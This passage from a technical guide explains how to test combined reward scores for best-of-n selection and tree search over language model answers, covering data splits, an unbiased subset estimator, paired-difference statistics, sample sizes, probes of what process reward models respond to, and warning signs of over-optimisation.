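The builder divides the prompts into calibration, tuning and test sets, keeping near copies of a prompt in the same set. The builder uses the calibration prompts, which need no labels, to compute each score's mean and spread, and the labelled tuning prompts to choose weights, caps, region boundaries and pool size. The builder doesn't use the test prompts until those choices are final.

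For best-of-n, the program generates one set of N answers to each test prompt and stores every component's raw score for each answer. Each selection rule then chooses from the same stored answers, so differences between the rules' results can't come from differences in sampling. After the rules have chosen, a program or person that can't see which rule picked which answer assigns the gold labels. If the builder publishes the scores, picks and labels for every prompt, a reviewer can recompute all the results.

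| The combined score beats | What the gain shows |
|---|---|
| A random pick from the pool | The scores contain some information about quality |
| Each score alone | Combining the scores helps |
| The raw sum | Rescaling helps |
| The sum of plain z-scores | Regions, caps or other additions help |

The SC-MCTS* ablation didn't include the last comparison, so it couldn't show that regions help. The random pick takes no extra work, because its expected gold reward is the average gold reward of the pool.

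A sum of z-scores with fixed divisors is a raw sum with different weights, so tuning the raw weights freely can reproduce it. The raw sum in the test should therefore use the weights a designer would choose by default, usually 1 each. In a tree search, each rule for combining scores also needs its own tuned exploration constant. Otherwise, the test can't separate the effect of better scores from the effect of more exploration.

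When answers can be marked right or wrong, two more reference points are useful: the accuracy of a majority vote over the final answers, and the share of prompts with at least one right answer in the pool, which no selection rule can exceed. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports both for pools of eight. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the majority vote reached 66.2% and the upper limit was 74.7%. The paper's three trial PRMs reached 64.4% to 65.5%, all below the majority vote.

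### Gold labels have errors too

A solution can reach the correct final answer through faulty reasoning, so a PRM that overlooks the faults can score higher on a test that checks only final answers. Zhang and colleagues trained one PRM on labels estimated by completing each partial solution several times, and another on human labels. The PRM trained on estimated labels did slightly better in best-of-8 (65.9% against 64.9%) but much worse at finding the first wrong step in a solution (40.1 against 56.5 out of 100). A search that uses step scores to drop partial solutions therefore also needs a test with step labels.

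An AI judge is cheaper than human labels but may be biased. *LUCID* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini, rating reasoning steps, underestimated the share of correct steps by about 30 percentage points for steps longer than 200 characters, compared with 7 to 10 points for shorter ones. Such a judge would underrate any selection rule that favours long steps, even if the steps were correct. Before using a judge as the gold reward, it is worth checking a few hundred of its ratings by hand, separately for short and long answers.

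### Gold reward at every n from one batch

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes an efficient way to estimate gold reward at a given n. The method samples N answers once, picks the answer with the highest proxy score from every possible subset of n, and averages the gold rewards of those picks. This needs fewer samples than repeatedly drawing n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score, which takes n new answers for each estimate.

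The program doesn't have to list the subsets. It sorts the answers by proxy score from lowest to highest. The i-th lowest answer wins a subset if it is in the subset and the other n − 1 members all rank below it. Its weight is therefore

weight of the i-th lowest = C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a (not the exploration constant). Multiplying each answer's gold value by its weight and adding the results gives an unbiased estimate, meaning that it is right on average over repeated batches.

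Take N = 4 with invented gold values:

| Rank by proxy | Gold value | Weight, n = 1 | Weight, n = 2 | Weight, n = 3 | Weight, n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.5 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 0.9 | 1/4 | 2/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Highest | 0.4 | 1/4 | 3/6 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Estimated gold reward | | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.40 |

For n = 2 the sum is 0 × 0.2 + 1/6 × 0.5 + 2/6 × 0.9 + 3/6 × 0.4, or 0.58. Gold reward peaks at n = 2 and then falls, because the answer with the highest proxy score has a gold score of only 0.4. A real test averages these curves over all the prompts. Plotting the average proxy score with the same weights shows whether the two curves diverge.

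The top answer always has a weight of n/N, so at n = N the estimate uses only one answer per prompt. Sampling several times more answers than the largest n of interest is safer. The points on the curve also share answers, so the curve can be smooth even when the estimates are imprecise. The highest of many noisy points tends to be too high, which is the winner's curse again, so the builder should pick n on the tuning prompts and report the gold reward at that n on the test prompts.

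The weights are valid only if an answer's proxy score is the same in every subset, which isn't true if the program normalises scores within the current pool. In that case, the program can draw random subsets from the stored answers, normalise the scores within each subset, and average the winners' gold values. If clipping or quantiles produce ties, each tied answer should get the average gold value of all the answers in that tie.

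### Tree search needs complete runs

This shortcut doesn't work for beam search or MCTS. A beam search of width 4 extends partial solutions that a search of width 2 would have dropped, so no subset of its final solutions shows what the narrower search would have returned. The builder has to run the whole search at each budget, such as widths 1, 2, 4 and 8, with several random seeds.

Testing a combined score takes a lot of compute. In Dalal and colleagues' experiments, a beam search of width 4 took about a week on one A100 GPU for one subject and one seed. With ten subjects and three seeds, that comes to about 30 GPU-weeks for each pairing of language model and scorer. Wide searches can also be noisier. For Llama guided by perplexity, the standard error at width 4 was about 2.6 times that at width 1, so the setting that took the most compute also needed the most repeated runs.

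A fair comparison of search methods gives each the same budget, counting the text it generates and then discards. One can also plot gold reward against the winners' average proxy score. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike on such a plot than on one against KL divergence. The proxy's statistics must be fixed for this, or the same proxy score will mean different things in different searches.

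### How many prompts a 3-point difference takes

Some prompts are hard for every method, so comparing two methods prompt by prompt removes much of the noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference d on each prompt and using

standard error = √(variance of d / number of prompts)

Suppose that on 1,000 prompts, method A solves 80 that B misses, and B solves 50 that A misses, so A leads by 3 percentage points. The per-prompt difference in their results, d, has a variance of 0.13 − 0.03², or 0.129, so the standard error is 1.1 points and the 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 5.2. If both methods solve about 70% of the prompts, treating their results as independent would give a standard error of 2.0 points and an interval from −1.0 to 7.0, which includes zero.

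For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, the required number of prompts is about

7.85 × variance of d / δ²

The variance depends on how often the methods disagree and on how much their answers change from run to run. For δ = 3 points:

| Situation | Variance of d | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| One method right and the other wrong on 5% of prompts | 0.049 | 430 |
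| The same, on 13% of prompts | 0.129 | 1,130 |
| Rule of thumb for two language models, 70% accuracy | 0.21 | 1,830 |
| Separate runs, one per method | 0.42 | 3,630 |
| Separate runs, ten per method, averaged | 0.12 | 1,020 |

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) is the source of the rule of thumb. It reports that for many benchmarks the variance of d is close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. The last two rows use Miller's example, in which prompts range evenly from impossible to certain and the two methods' success rates have a correlation of 0.5. Without run-to-run noise, the same example requires about 730 prompts. Miller's paper gives 969 because it uses 1/9 for the variance of d, but its formula gives 1/12. About 1,000 prompts is therefore a reasonable minimum, and 2,000 is safer. With 152 problems, as in the SC-MCTS* ablation, and disagreement on 13% of them, a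 test can reliably detect only differences of about 8 points or more.

Wang found that differences between runs usually add more noise than the choice of questions, so averaging several runs helps. For best-of-n, the subset estimator already does much of this averaging. But ten runs on one prompt don't count as ten independent prompts, so the builder should average the runs for each prompt before computing the standard error. Miller gives an example in which treating related questions as independent made the standard error too small by a factor of three.

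A combined score with three components has six alternatives to beat: the random pick, the three single scores, the raw sum and the plain z-scores. With six tests, one may look significant by luck. Holm's correction allows for this by requiring the smallest of the six p-values to be below 0.05/6, or about 0.008, before relaxing the limit for the next. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free software library that does these calculations. When it was applied to nine language models tested on about 14,000 questions, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. The individual answers weren't public, so this test couldn't compare the models question by question and may have missed real differences. If one main comparison is named in advance, such as the full method against plain z-scores, it doesn't need the correction.

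*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses two further safeguards that suit this test. The first is to compare two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise. A builder can do this by running one selection rule twice with different seeds. The second is to set in advance the largest difference that will be treated as no difference. If that limit is 1 point, an interval from −0.6 to 0.8 supports the claim that two rules are equally good, but an interval from −3 to 4 doesn't, even though neither difference is significant.

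### What step-level reward models respond to

An average gain doesn't show why a scorer prefers some answers, and a scorer that relies on a superficial feature may fail on new prompts. Several studies have changed a scorer's input to investigate what its preferences depend on.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *What Are Step-Level Reward Models Rewarding?*, split each step of a mathematical solution into a plan in words and the calculation that carries it out. They used MCTS to find better and worse steps, then trained reward models that saw different parts of the solution. Each reward model guided a search that sampled five next steps and kept the best. The table shows the gains in percentage points over a single unguided solution by Llama-3-8B, for reward models built on DeepSeek-Math-7B:

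| What the reward model saw | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| All plans and calculations so far | +7.7 | +7.4 |
| All calculations, no words | +7.4 | +8.5 |
| Only the latest calculation | +3.6 | +6.3 |
| All earlier steps and the next plan, before its calculation | +0.9 | −0.2 |

Leaving out the words made no significant difference, and the same held for reward models built on Qwen2-7B. Including earlier calculations did help, so the models weren't only checking the arithmetic of the latest step. Ma and colleagues conclude that such models can judge whether calculations follow from each other but have difficulty judging reasoning in words. The last row is weaker evidence for this, because that model scored a plan before anyone had carried it out and so couldn't catch errors in the calculation. Still, a PRM may not detect a false explanation beside a correct equation.

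*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that reward models' scores changed little when the question was removed and only the solution was scored. With a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, best-of-16 averaged 66.1% on four mathematics benchmarks without the question and 66.5% with it, compared with 64.4% for the language model alone. Changing the numbers in the question or removing solution steps affected the scores much more. The PRM's scores therefore do depend on whether a solution conflicts with the question, but most of the PRM's benefit comes from judging whether the solution is consistent with itself. A coherent solution to a slightly different problem might still score well.

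Length can also affect results, but not always in the same direction. *CoLD* (2025) found that a PRM gave higher scores to longer steps than to shorter ones with the same meaning. Ma and colleagues found that their searches favoured solutions with fewer steps, although nothing in the method explicitly rewarded this.

A builder can repeat these tests on a few dozen stored answers by separately swapping in another prompt's question, changing a number, and padding the steps without changing their meaning. If padding raises a score by half of its within-prompt spread, many selections can depend on length. If a score barely drops when the question is swapped, it contains little information about whether the answer fits the prompt.

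### Warning signs

Some problems show up before any gold labels arrive, but most need labels to confirm them:

| Warning sign | What it suggests | Check that confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| One score explains nearly all the variance of the sum | The other scores hardly affect the choice | Apply the share formula within each prompt, then remove the other scores and count how many winners change |
| Raw scores leave the calibration range | The search has reached outputs on which nobody has tested the scorer | Label winners from inside and outside the range and compare their gold reward |
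| Component scores disagree on the winners | An error in one score may be deciding the choice | Compare the gold reward of winners that lead on one score only with that of winners high on all |
| Winners grow longer or more alike as n rises | The search favours length or a repeated trick | Run the padding test, and compare winners with other answers of similar length to the same prompt |
| Gold reward levels off while the proxy climbs | Over-optimisation, or a pool with no better answers left | Plot both with the subset estimator, next to the best gold reward available in each pool |

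None of these signs is proof. Uncorrelated scores often rank good answers differently, and the selected answers may be similar because they are all correct. For the last row, the highest gold reward among the n candidates separates the two explanations. If it keeps rising with n while the selected answers stop improving, the scorer is the cause. If it has also levelled off, a better scorer won't help much.

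A builder should read the cases where a wider search turns a right answer into a wrong one. Dalal and colleagues examined 25 such cases and found that the wrong solution consistently had the higher score. But wider searches generally find higher scores, so the builder should also read the cases where widening corrected a mistake.

If the outputs the search selects grow longer, subtracting a length penalty may not be enough. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a length correction during training did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse. After any length correction, the builder has to measure the gold curve again.

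### Where no gold labels exist

Without gold labels, a builder can still check whether one score dominates, whether scores have drifted and whether padding changes which output wins. Small score margins can suggest that a scorer is unsuited to a wide search. But these checks can't find the number of candidates, n, at which quality starts to fall. HedgeTune can't either without gold labels, because it needs gold scores.

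A second reward model can only partly replace human judgement. Nakano and colleagues trained one on separate data to score the outputs that best-of-n selected. It predicted human preferences well up to n = 64, but they expected it to overestimate quality at larger n, because the search would eventually select outputs that both models overrate. The two models' scores alone are not enough to identify the n at which this begins.

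People can often at least compare two answers. A blind test can pair the search's winner with a random answer from the same pool, using a different prompt for each comparison. About 200 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 60%. Repeating the test at a small and a large n would reveal a big decline in the win rate, but not a difference of 3 percentage points.

For a long proof or a research plan, the people comparing answers may miss the same errors as the scorer. A builder can then measure the best n on easier tasks with checkable answers, but how well that n carries over to the harder task is unknown.
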